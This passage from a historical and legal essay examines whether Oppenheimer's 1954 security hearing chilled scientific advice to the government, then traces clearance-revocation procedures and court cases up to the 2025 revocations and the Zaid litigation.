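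The scientists were right to doubt Strauss. In *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the AEC's official historians, Hewlett and Holl, quote a telephone call of 10 May 1954 between Strauss and William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel. Strauss and Mitchell discussed several scientists who had testified at the hearing and who, in Strauss's view, were also working for Oppenheimer's side. Strauss thought the AEC "can't overlook this" when it dealt with their records in future.

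The call took place four days after the hearing closed. Strauss was proposing to hold witnesses' sworn support for a colleague against them, the kind of penalty he disowned in his letter to Los Alamos. The call does not show that he acted on the proposal, and several of Oppenheimer's best-known witnesses went on to higher posts. But a scientist would have had reason to suspect that the AEC was keeping track of who had supported Oppenheimer.

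### Did people leave?

The GAC warned the AEC in July that morale in the laboratories was low, but Hewlett and Holl found that "no mass exodus of disenchanted scientists occurred". Recruitment did not lag, and no vital programme lacked qualified people. On this evidence, the prediction in the Los Alamos petition was wrong.

Although Hewlett and Holl were the AEC's own historians, they do not seem to have played down the damage. They also concluded that the AEC had permanently lost the full confidence of the country's scientists because of the case. Many had once thought of the AEC as their own agency, which had freed them from military control, but now saw that it could destroy one of their leaders.

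Resignations are a better measure of anger than of fear, because a frightened scientist is likely to stay in his job and say less. Staffing figures also leave out people who never applied. If the laboratories filled their vacancies with people who cared less about the Oppenheimer case or had fewer doubts about weapons, the number of scientists would stay the same while their range of opinion narrowed. Hewlett and Holl say that nobody has systematically determined how the case affected individual careers.

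Part-time consultants could refuse more easily than laboratory staff, because they kept their university salaries, but there is even less evidence about them. In November 1954 the GAC discussed why universities in the Midwest were reluctant to share a particle accelerator at Argonne. Isidor Rabi, the chairman, said the universities disliked the site and feared red tape, "security difficulties" and the loss of their individuality. The security rules were evidently a deterrent, but they had been in force for years, and nobody at the meeting connected the problem with Oppenheimer.

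The government could also have lost independent advice by ending advisers' clearances. In the same discussions, Warren Johnson, a chemist on the committee, recalled that the AEC had earlier tried to build up a pool of cleared people in the universities whom it could consult when needed. Now it tended to end the clearances of people who had left its projects. Another member, Eger Murphree, saw no security advantage in this. The committee told Strauss that keeping such people cleared would be "healthy and desirable". An outside expert who loses his clearance for routine administrative reasons may not feel threatened, but he can no longer give informed advice.

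### The GAC, five months later

The GAC is an obvious place to look for signs that the case made advisers timid. Its advice had appeared in the charges, and Kenneth Nichols, who had signed them, still attended its meetings as the AEC's general manager. The minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954) for 3 and 4 November show its members discussing how far their advice should go.

Three members had just joined, so Rabi explained the committee's role to them. He stressed the word "General" in its name and said that it was not a committee of special technical advisers. He said it received questions involving general policy, military matters, economics and international affairs, had sometimes raised them itself, and had not hesitated to go beyond the technical side of a problem. Rabi had testified for Oppenheimer in April. He was now defending much of what the Gray Board's majority had criticised,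 presenting it as the committee's normal practice.

His colleagues were less sure. James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Laboratories, broadly agreed but wanted the committee to say which of its recommendations were technical and which were about policy. Eugene Wigner, a physicist at Princeton, replied that it was often hard to tell which were which. Walter Whitman, a chemical engineer, said he could give technical advice but was "personally hesitant" to judge the wisdom of actions outside the technical domain.

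Whitman's remark looks like an example of the chilling effect. He had testified that spring that Oppenheimer was no more of a security risk than he himself was. But he did not say that the case had made him hesitant, and an engineer may reasonably doubt his own competence on foreign policy. He also did not stick to his rule. Later the same day he urged the committee to recommend that the AEC release more information about radioactive fallout, so that the public could prepare its civil defences. He called it bad policy to withhold the facts until the information was complete. This was advice about secrecy, given to an agency that was embarrassed about fallout after its test in March had contaminated a Japanese fishing crew.

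The committee adopted his suggestion. Rabi wrote to Strauss on 23 November that the public urgently needed more information. In the same letter he said that the AEC's intelligence group seemed to have weakened, and complained that the absence of most of the commissioners had markedly reduced the value of the meeting. The members also asked for a thorough review, in about six months, of one approach to the nuclear-powered aircraft, to decide whether to continue or change that approach. The aircraft project had strong support in the Air Force.

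None of this resembles the report of October 1949. The committee endorsed the AEC's next series of weapons tests and did not question the hydrogen bomb, which was about to enter the stockpile. But the AEC had not asked it a question as momentous as the one in 1949. One meeting cannot show how the committee behaved for years, and its chairman was unusually secure and blunt. Still, it is fair to say that the GAC had not become a panel of yes-men by the end of 1954.

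### The case for lasting damage

Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue in *American Prometheus* (2005), their biography of Oppenheimer, that the case was a turning point. Just after the war, scientists had advised on public questions almost as philosophers. After 1954, they argue, scientists knew that the state wanted them only as experts on narrow scientific issues. A scientist could no longer publish dissent from policy, as Oppenheimer had in a 1953 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and expect to stay on government boards. Bird and Sherwin cite the sociologist Daniel Bell, who thought the case had ended the scientists' "messianic role".

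Paul Rubinson makes a related argument in *Redefining Science* (2016), a history of scientists and nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but he focuses less on outright silence than on how scientists learned to dissent. Those who made moral arguments against the bomb, such as the chemist Linus Pauling, were no longer accepted as respectable advisers. Those who kept that standing argued about detection, reliability and cost. On this view, a scientist could oppose a weapon for years and still have conceded the most important point, that his moral objections did not belong in his advice.

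This account explains the evidence better than fear alone, and it fits Whitman's hesitation. But narrower advice may also be better advice. In 1949 the GAC had mixed its technical estimates with moral judgements, which made both easier to attack. Fisk's proposal to label the two separately would have answered that criticism without suppressing either. An outside observer cannot tell whether an adviser dropped a moral argument out of fear or because he decided that making it was not his job.

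Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) shows that loyalty investigations and clearance disputes were already constraining scientists in the late 1940s. In 1948, a congressional committee attacked the physicist Edward Condon, director of the National Bureau of Standards, as a weak link in atomic security. Leaders of the scientists' movement increasingly turned from public campaigning to quiet work with officials. If scientists were already more cautious by 1950, Oppenheimer's hearing cannot explain the whole difference between 1946 and 1956.

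The hearing could still have done harm, although attacks on scientists began earlier. The victims in the 1940s were mostly people whom officials could do without, and Condon kept his post despite being attacked, so a scientist might have assumed that someone as eminent as Oppenheimer was safe. But by 1954 the people with most to fear had already had several years to learn caution, or were gone. The hearing was most likely to change the behaviour of established advisers who had felt secure, whose later record is also the easiest to follow.

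### Advice after Sputnik

That record is the strongest evidence against Bird and Sherwin. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower wanted scientists closer to him. He moved an existing advisory committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and made MIT president James Killian its chairman and his own science adviser.

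Testifying for Oppenheimer did not keep Rabi, Hans Bethe, Robert Bacher and Jerrold Zacharias out of the White House, whatever Strauss had wanted to write in their records. All four served on the new committee in its early days, even Zacharias, a supposed member of ZORC, the cabal that the Air Force's witness had described to the Gray Board.

They also gave Eisenhower advice that the AEC and the Pentagon did not want to hear. Early in 1958 Bethe led a government study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. That April the committee advised Eisenhower that a halt to testing would benefit the country, although Strauss, Teller and much of the military opposed it. Fisk then led the Western scientists at a conference in Geneva where experts from both sides worked out how to monitor a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn,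 and the pause lasted almost three years. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

This advice closely resembled that of 1949, when Rabi and Fermi proposed a pledge that also relied on detecting tests from a distance. Oppenheimer's disarmament panel had suggested a test ban in 1952. Six years later Rabi was again recommending restraint in nuclear weapons, and this time the President was willing to listen.

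That willingness makes the episode harder to interpret. Eisenhower was looking for a way to limit testing, and Killian's committee gave him scientific grounds for one. An adviser who opposes the AEC with the President's encouragement risks much less than one who opposes the President. The committee also gave its advice in private, and the most important part concerned detection and the state of American weapons. Rubinson could reasonably claim the episode as an example of the narrow, technical dissent that the system tolerated.

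Scientists did not stop opposing weapons policy after 1954. Bird and Sherwin make a narrower claim, about scientists who dissent in public and expect to go on advising. The test-ban episode does not contradict it, because the scientists involved mostly did not dissent in public. A harder test of this claim came under President Nixon.

### How Nixon removed a committee

By 1969 the science advisers had lost much of their influence, and some of them openly disagreed with the administration on two expensive projects. One was an antiballistic missile system, meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen device, had argued in *Scientific American* in 1968 that an attacker could defeat such a system with decoys and other simple measures. Several former science advisers, including Killian, also criticised the system before Congress.

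The other was a supersonic airliner that the government was subsidising. Garwin chaired a review for the White House in 1969 and recommended that the government stop paying. The administration kept his report confidential. In 1970 Garwin, by then a member of PSAC again, testified to Congress against the airliner without revealing the report's contents, and Congress ended the funding the next year.

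In January 1973, soon after his re-election, Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee and the White House science office. He was cutting White House staff generally, so dissent by committee members may not have been the only reason. But officials had resented the dissent, and most histories of the committee treat it as an important reason. Congress re-established a science office in 1976.

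Unlike Strauss, Nixon did not need anyone to search a file, call witnesses or find that an adviser had a defective character. Garwin kept his reputation and went on doing classified work for the government for decades. This was far more humane to individual advisers than the treatment of Oppenheimer. But Nixon removed the whole committee, including members who had said nothing in public, and did not have to defend the decision before any board.

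Officials had considered quieter methods long before 1973. According to Hewlett and Holl, Commissioner Thomas Murray argued in 1951 against reappointing Enrico Fermi to the GAC, because dropping Fermi would set a precedent for dropping Oppenheimer a year later. In 1954, Murray wrote that a lack of enthusiasm was not a matter for a tribunal. The two positions are consistent, because he thought an official was entitled to choose his advisers but not to punish them through the security system. A study that looked only at clearance cases would miss this kind of pressure, which an adviser who wants another term has good reason to feel.

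Unlike Oppenheimer in 1949, Garwin could argue against the airliner using noise levels, fuel costs and other facts that were public or that outsiders could work out. The dissent that is easiest to find from the 1960s and 1970s is therefore about subjects advisers could discuss openly, and it may be a poor guide to what happened in classified meetings.

### The penalty on the other side

Edward Teller was also punished for his testimony, though by colleagues rather than the government. After the AEC published the transcript, many physicists regarded what he had said about Oppenheimer as a betrayal. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, recalled hatred at the laboratory "so thick, you could cut it with a knife", in an interview quoted by Jaeggli. When Teller visited that summer, Robert Christy, an old friend who had once shared a house with him, refused to shake his hand.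 Colleagues at other institutions avoided him for years, and some never forgave him.

Teller kept his clearance, and his official influence grew. He joined the GAC in 1956, directed the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1958 to 1960 and received the AEC's Fermi Award in 1962, a year before Oppenheimer did. Teller lost friends, which was a serious penalty, but he could still advise the government, while Oppenheimer lost the access his advice depended on.

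Even so, an honest witness who had real doubts about a popular colleague could learn from Teller's treatment to keep them to himself. The lesson would have been strongest at places like Los Alamos, where most neighbours were also colleagues. If officials had later asked scientists there about another eminent physicist, they might have heard less criticism than the scientists privately felt. Many of Teller's critics would say they shunned him for helping to ruin a man, not for disagreeing about bombs. Strauss likewise said he was not punishing an opinion. A cautious bystander could not be sure that either claim was true.

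In 1959 the Senate refused to confirm Strauss as Secretary of Commerce, which ended his career in government. David Hill, a physicist who had signed the Los Alamos petition, testified against him. The Oppenheimer hearing had not deterred Hill from criticizing powerful officials, though by then Strauss had left the AEC and had many enemies in Congress.

### What surveys found

Researchers have also tried to measure political fear by asking people about it. Three studies are particularly relevant, although none is about nuclear weapons advisers.

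Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook published *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1952. They interviewed several dozen people at length, mostly federal employees in Washington, about life under the government's loyalty programme. Employees described avoiding certain acquaintances, organisations and magazines, often without knowing whether anyone would object to them. One said that if Communists liked apple pie, he saw no reason to stop eating it himself, but he would. The interviews are good evidence of how the fear worked. Employees had no known rule to follow, so they stayed well away from anything that might look suspicious. The sample was too small and informal to show how common this was, and the study appeared two years before Oppenheimer's hearing, so it cannot show any effect of the hearing.

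The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens had a much larger sample and better timing. For *The Academic Mind* (1958), interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges in the spring of 1955, less than a year after the AEC's decision. Lazarsfeld and Thielens classified nearly half of them as apprehensive, using an index built from questions about worry and caution. Far fewer reported specific acts of self-censorship. About 9% said they had recently toned down something they had written because they worried it might cause too much controversy.

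If the professors answered honestly, many more of them were anxious than had changed what they published, so a survey that measured only anxiety would overstate the damage to open discussion. But the 9% figure may be too low, because a professor who avoids a subject altogether has nothing to tone down.

Lazarsfeld and Thielens did not interview the same people in 1953, so their figures cannot show whether apprehension rose after the hearing or had begun to fall as McCarthy lost influence. Their respondents had also lived through years of loyalty oaths, dismissals and congressional investigations. A historian or an economist with no clearance had less reason than a weapons physicist to take Oppenheimer's case as a warning.

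The third study, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), deals mainly with scientists and engineers. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that led to the investigation of many academics, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Several prominent prosecutions collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

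| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the country | 61% |
| Avoided applying for federal grants, among those who had previously held them | 45% |
| Were afraid of conducting research | 42% |

The grant figure is the most informative because nearly half of these academics, who had done well under the old system, said they were giving up money to reduce their exposure to the government. Xie and colleagues also used publication records to show that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving American institutions after 2018. This is stronger evidence than the survey alone, because people who say they are thinking of leaving often stay.

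But the pandemic, anti-Asian violence and better offers from Chinese universities all came in the same years. The more worried academics may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The comparison with 1954 is also loose, because officials were mainly investigating these scientists' foreign connections, not their advice. The closest parallel is the Illinois physicists' fear of guilt by association.

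In the surveys, people in all three groups reported changing their behaviour because of what had happened to others, which makes a general chilling effect quite believable. But the surveys don't estimate how much Oppenheimer's hearing added to the existing fear, or how much advice the government lost.

### What evidence would settle it

The simplest study would compare the GAC's advice before and after the hearing. A researcher could remove the dates from the committee's letters and ask experts to judge how often the GAC opposed something the AEC wanted. Many of the records have been declassified, some with deletions.

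The committee may not have made enough decisions for this to work. Suppose it opposed one in ten of the AEC's proposals before 1954 and, out of fear, only one in twenty afterwards. The researcher would need about 435 proposals from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. The GAC held 30 meetings in its first five and a half years. If each covered eight items, as the November 1954 meeting did, that makes 240 items, and many of those were requests for information or other matters on which the AEC had no settled view. Even with 240 usable cases from each period, the chance of detecting that opposition had halved would be only a little better than even.

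Even if advisers raised fewer objections after 1954, fear might not be the reason. New members joined the committee that year, the hydrogen bomb now worked, and the AEC may have stopped making proposals that it expected the committee to reject. Scientists who advised the government on medicine or astronomy and did not need a clearance would be a useful comparison group, because they lived through the same McCarthy years but had less to fear from the AEC. If nuclear advisers became more agreeable after June 1954 and these scientists did not, the hearing would be a much more likely cause. It would be more likely still if the change was largest among advisers with left-wing friends or a Communist relative.

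Private papers might be more revealing than any count. If a physicist wrote to his wife or in his diary that a weapon was a mistake, and in the same month advised the AEC to build it, a historian would have direct evidence of self-censorship. A few such cases would show that it happened, though not how often. Scientists who turned down a consultancy or never applied for a clearance are harder to trace. To find them, a historian would have to search the laboratories' recruitment files for offers that people refused and the reasons they gave.

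## What protects a cleared adviser today?

An adviser today can look up the procedure for revoking a clearance, whereas a scientist who objected to a weapon in 1954 had little idea what officials could do to hers. Officials are supposed to give their reasons in writing, hear the adviser's answer and allow an appeal. But most of these rights come from presidential orders, which a president can change, and judges rarely ask whether a revocation was justified. In 2025 the government admitted in court that it had revoked one man's clearance without using the procedure.

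### From Greene to the present rules

William Greene was an engineer who managed a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, many of them through his former wife. Greene lost his job and could find work only as a draftsman, at about a quarter of his old salary. At his hearing, officials relied on statements by informants he never met and could not question.

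The Supreme Court ruled for Greene in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Defense Department to take away a man's livelihood without letting him confront his accusers. The justices did not decide whether the Constitution would allow a hearing without that confrontation if Congress or the President authorised it.

Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865 in February 1960, and it still covers people who work for government contractors. They get a written statement of reasons, time to prepare, a lawyer if they want one, and a chance to appear in person. They can also cross-examine people who gave evidence against them, with exceptions for some confidential informants. Eisenhower added that refusing clearance was "in no sense" a judgement on a person's loyalty. Commissioner Zuckert had complained in 1954 that people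 confused the two.

President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, of 1995, applies across the government and expressly includes experts and consultants. Once an agency decides that someone does not meet the standard for access, the order sets out these steps:

1. The agency explains its reasons in writing, in as much detail as national security permits.
2. If she asks, it gives her the documents it relied on, so far as freedom-of-information and privacy law would let her have them.
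3. She may hire a lawyer at her own expense, reply in writing and ask for a review.
4. At some point she may appear in person before someone other than the investigators.
5. The agency tells her the result of the review, the reasons for it and who made the decision.
6. She may appeal in writing to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The head of the agency can take the final decision personally.

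An agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would reveal secrets, and can bypass the whole procedure after finding it incompatible with national security. Both findings are conclusive. Clinton's order also includes the usual statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

The Department of Energy has its own, more generous rules for nuclear secrets, in Part 710 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They succeed the procedures the AEC used against Oppenheimer, and they too cover consultants. The department can suspend a person's access before sending a letter that sets out its concerns. The person then has 20 days to ask for a hearing. An administrative judge from the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is separate from its security staff, hears witnesses under oath and writes a decision. Either side can appeal to a panel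 of three. The office publishes its decisions with the names removed, so a lawyer can look up how the department has treated people with similar records.

### Oppenheimer's case under the present rules

Several of the worst features of the 1954 hearing would now break the rules more plainly. Strauss could not choose the judge today. Part 710 requires the department's lawyer to help bring out favourable facts as well as unfavourable ones, which Roger Robb did not see as his job in 1954. The appeal panel decides on the existing record, so Nichols could not send it a new argument that the defence had never seen.

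The grounds for denying a clearance have also changed. Since 2017 officials across the government have used thirteen guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence, debt, drink, drugs and the handling of secrets. None covers opinions about weapons or a lack of enthusiasm for a programme, so an official who applied them honestly would have trouble fitting the hydrogen bomb paragraph of Nichols's letter under any of them.

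The Chevalier story would clearly fall under the guideline on personal conduct, which covers lying to a security officer. Oppenheimer could respond that the guideline also allows for the passage of time and for people who correct a falsehood. The department could point to his dinner with Chevalier in Paris three weeks before his suspension. He would get a much fairer hearing, but he might lose anyway because officials must still resolve doubts in favour of national security.

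Some of Oppenheimer's other difficulties would remain today. He could lose access months before anyone heard his side, and the rules do not guarantee his lawyer a clearance. Officials could also take the easier option that Rabi recommended and not consult him. An agency can drop an adviser's clearance because it no longer needs the adviser. That is not a finding that the adviser fails the standard, so the steps in Clinton's order do not apply. This spares the adviser a judgement on their character, but it also lets officials get rid of an awkward adviser without explaining why.

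### Why judges stay out

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced Trident submarines. After giving him a chance to reply, the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Board could not review the substance of the clearance decision.

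Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that officials deciding on a clearance have to predict whether a person might someday give away secrets, perhaps under pressure, and that an outside body without their expertise cannot sensibly say they predicted wrong. He added that nobody has a right to a clearance, and quoted the "clearly consistent" test from Eisenhower's 1953 order.

Leaving predictions about risk to officials is sensible in most cases. A judge who restores a spy's access may do enormous harm and has little to go on beyond the file. The Oppenheimer case supports Blackmun's point about prediction, since Smyth and Strauss read the same record and reached opposite conclusions about the risk. But the rule also protects an official who has made no real prediction and only wants to be rid of someone.

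Courts have since extended the decision well beyond Egan's situation. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and he sued, alleging that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* that judges could not hear any of these claims, including the constitutional ones. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disability Discrimination/Retaliation (7th Cir.)* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, applied the same rule in April 2026 to a man who said officials had delayed his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination.

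Some lawyers think courts have read too much into *Egan*. The Supreme Court was interpreting a statute about one administrative board, and a contributor to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, calls the opinion frequently misunderstood. The Lee ruling is also narrower than it first looks because, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains, it requires only that Congress speak clearly if it wants to restrict the President's power over clearances. Congress could therefore give judges a larger role, and it has already limited that power in one respect, for whistleblowers.

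### Whistleblowers and dissenters

In 2012, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 forbade officials to use clearances to punish whistleblowers. Congress put a similar rule into law in 2014, at 50 U.S.C. 3341(j). An agency may not revoke an employee's clearance in reprisal for a lawful disclosure to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general. The employee must reasonably believe the disclosure shows a violation of the law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

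She can take her complaint to an inspector general and, if that fails, ask for a panel of inspectors general from other agencies. The agency can still win by showing that it would have revoked the clearance anyway, and the reviewers must give great deference to its view of the threat. The statute does not let her take the case to court.

Most unwelcome advice falls outside this protection. When the GAC's members opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, they were advising against a lawful programme, not accusing anybody of breaking the law or wasting money. The phrase "danger to public safety" fits a leaking reactor much better than a national strategy, though a lawyer could try to argue that it covers a bomb able to devastate hundreds of square miles. The main whistleblower law for civil servants also excludes disagreements over lawful policy decisions unless they reveal one of the listed kinds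 of wrongdoing.

An adviser can therefore claim protection for reporting that a laboratory falsified its test results, but generally not for arguing that accurate results show the weapon to be a bad idea. She could try to present her disagreement as a report of gross mismanagement, but that would turn her advice into an accusation against her colleagues, and her argument would probably get less consideration.

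### Thirty-seven names

On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, published a memo on X revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials. Barnes and Haberman report in the New York Times that she said she was acting at President Trump's direction. "Being entrusted with a security clearance is a privilege, not a right," she wrote. The Supreme Court had said much the same in *Egan*.

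In her announcement, Gabbard accused the 37 of "politicizing and manipulating intelligence", leaking secrets and/or deliberately violating tradecraft standards, the professional rules for analysts (Allen, 2025, *Gabbard Pulls Security Clearance of 37 Intelligence Professionals*). The memo listed similar grounds and other conduct that damaged trust. Gabbard also terminated any government jobs and contracts the 37 held, according to The Washington Times (2025).

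Leaking is an ordinary reason to revoke a clearance. Politicising intelligence could also be a good reason, if officials can show that an analyst knowingly distorted a finding. But an official can make the same charge against any analyst whose honest conclusion was politically inconvenient. Many of the 37 people who lost their clearances had worked on Russia or on foreign threats to American elections, subjects on which Trump had long disputed the intelligence agencies' findings. Shelby Pierson, one of the 37, had warned Congress about Russian meddling in the 2020 election. At least three were serving senior officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a data scientist at the National Security Agency.

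Because Gabbard's announcement linked its accusations with "and/or", an analyst on her list could not tell whether the analyst was accused of leaking a document, slanting a report or doing something else. Nichols's letter to Oppenheimer was unfair in several ways, but it gave dates, names and sums of money, so Oppenheimer could answer it point by point.

On 8 September, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025), led by Jim Himes, wrote to Gabbard to ask what evidence she had against each person, who had gathered it, whether the agencies' own security officials had agreed, and whether the 37 had received notice or a chance to appeal. They wanted answers by 19 September. They argued that evidence of misconduct by so many people would mean something was badly wrong with how the agencies granted clearances, and that without such evidence, the country had thrown away expertise it needed.

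Only Democrats signed the letter, and they were clearly suspicious of Gabbard's motives. They called the chilling effect on intelligence staff "impossible to overstate", although nobody had measured it. Still, their questions were mostly factual, and an agency that had followed Clinton's order would have had the answers on file.

Harry Hannah, one of the 37, gave his account a year later in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet*. He had worked in intelligence for 41 years, retired from the CIA in 2018 and was working for a contractor. He learned of the revocation when a friend who had seen the list emailed him. Hannah did not use X and had some trouble finding the announcement. He says that nobody interviewed him or told his managers of any concern beforehand, and that nobody had contacted him since to explain. The only other message went to his employer, with instructions to end his access,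 and he lost his job.

Hannah says he was not a Russia analyst, had no part in the 2016 assessment of Russian interference, and does not know why he was on the list. He believes the aim was to frighten people still in government into silence, but that is his inference, and he was writing for a group of former officials that is strongly critical of the administration. His account of getting no notice is better evidence, because the government could disprove it by producing a single letter.

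| | Oppenheimer, 1953–54 | What Clinton's order requires | Hannah, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In person, then by letter | In writing | An email from a friend |
| Charges | 24 allegations about him | As detailed as security permits | General misconduct alleged against 37 people together |
| Hearing | Almost four weeks, with 40 witnesses | A chance to appear in person | None |
| Reasons | Published opinions on both sides | In writing, naming who decided | None beyond the announcement |
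| Appeal | To the AEC, in writing only | To a panel of at least three | None offered |

The table makes the AEC look better than it was, since it leaves out the wiretaps and the week the board spent with Robb and the FBI files. But the AEC left a record, which Granholm could use in 2022 to identify the rules the AEC had broken. A future official who wanted to reconsider Hannah's case might have little more than a list of names to work from.

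Clinton's order allows for secret evidence by letting an agency head find that the normal steps would endanger national security. None of the grounds that the House Democrats quoted from Gabbard's memo is such a finding. Her defenders could say that the President has the final word on secrets and that some of the evidence may be secret, but even a real need for secrecy would rarely explain why nobody could tell a man that he had lost his clearance.

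Gabbard had already revoked other clearances that year. Her office's *First 100 Days* (ODNI, 2025) lists Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton among those affected, along with the 51 people who had signed an open letter about Hunter Biden. Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* reports that Trump himself revoked any clearance held by Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency during Trump's first term. Krebs had publicly contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Election security was his field, so his case comes closest of these to an expert losing access after giving an unwelcome professional opinion.

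### What Mark Zaid won

The fullest court ruling on the recent revocations concerns Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid had held a clearance for more than twenty years when Trump named him and 14 other people in a March 2025 memorandum, saying that their access was "no longer in the national interest". The agencies ended his access, and he sued.

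Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid that December, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The government argued that under *Egan* the court could not review the case. Ali replied that Egan and Lee had each challenged an agency's judgement of them as individuals, whereas no agency had judged Zaid individually. A court could decide whether the government was allowed to skip the assessment it gave everyone else, though not whether Zaid deserved a clearance.

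Ali relied on two D.C. Circuit decisions. In 1993 the court held that judges could consider whether questions put to clearance holders violated their constitutional rights. In 2012 it allowed a claim that an employee started a clearance investigation by knowingly reporting false information. He also quoted the government's brief in *Egan*, in which its lawyers accepted that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether an agency had followed its procedures.

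Ali found that Zaid was likely to win on three constitutional grounds:

- Freedom of speech. Ali found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the sole reason for the revocation. Trump had publicly called him a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him for treason.
- Due process. The government had damaged both his career and his reputation without a hearing. Losing a clearance does not by itself imply disloyalty, but Gabbard's office had announced that those affected "abused public trust for political purposes".
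- The right to a lawyer. Zaid's clients could not use the lawyer they had chosen. The government had even denied him access to a whistleblower complaint that he had helped to write.

The last ground also matters to advisers. If the government can revoke the clearances of lawyers who take such cases, the next adviser may, like Oppenheimer, have no lawyer in the room when officials discuss secret evidence.

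On due process, Hannah's position looks similar to Zaid's, since he lost his work after a public accusation of misconduct. But Ali's order protected only Zaid and not the other 14 people in the memorandum, according to the Associated Press' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025).

The ruling would help an adviser less than it helped Zaid. A lawyer's advocacy for a client is protected speech, but the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and advising the government is often one of those duties. An outside consultant may have a better, though uncertain, argument than a full-time official. Krebs, who spoke publicly after leaving office, would probably have a better claim than an analyst who dissented only in a classified memo.

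An adviser whose past raises real security concerns would also find it harder to prove retaliation, because she has to show that the government's legitimate reasons would not have led it to act anyway. Zaid could show this because nobody had produced any legitimate reasons. Against Oppenheimer, the government would have cited the recording of his interview with Pash as one.

The larger weakness is that Ali's reasoning protects people mainly from careless officials. If an agency sends a letter, holds an interview and writes down a judgement about the individual, *Lee* makes it very hard for a court to examine whether that judgement was honest. An official who wants to punish dissent is therefore legally safer following such a procedure, as Strauss did, than publishing a list. Under these cases Oppenheimer could today sue over the illegal wiretaps or the private briefing of the board, but he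 could not ask a judge to decide that Smyth had been right. If he won, he would probably get a new hearing, not his clearance.

In January 2026 the government's lawyers said they would obey Ali's order while they appealed, but left open whether the agencies might revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* (2026).

### The appeal

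Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 14 May 2026. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer said courts could not review a President's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was the holder's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. The government had taken a much narrower position before the Supreme Court in *Egan*.

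That reading of the President's powers is consistent, though, and one of the judges seemed open to part of it. Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, pressed Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, on whether earlier cases had barred courts from reviewing the revocation decision itself. Law & Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation* describes her asking what would happen if a president repealed the existing orders on clearances and then made an individual decision himself. Lowell said the courts could still examine how he had made it.

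Rao's question shows how little supports the present system. The Court decided *Greene* on the ground that neither Congress nor the President had authorized an unfair hearing, and most of today's procedural protections come from the executive orders that followed. If a president may withdraw those orders and decide alone, the procedure protects an adviser only from officials whom the President has not chosen to support. Officials had that support in Oppenheimer's case, since Eisenhower himself approved the "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information.

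The same judges heard the government's appeals of its lower-court losses to four law firms whose clearances Trump had also targeted: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of winning at least part of the appeals. The panel was expected to rule within weeks of the argument, but *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore, 2025) lists Zaid's suit as ongoing.

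Courts have been more willing to enforce procedures when the dispute is about a job. In 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring the CIA and Gabbard's office to let intelligence officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired them over assignments connected with diversity programmes. The government then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. A similar ruling might let an adviser appeal her dismissal, but she could not do classified work again without a clearance.

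### Frank Kendall and Air Force One

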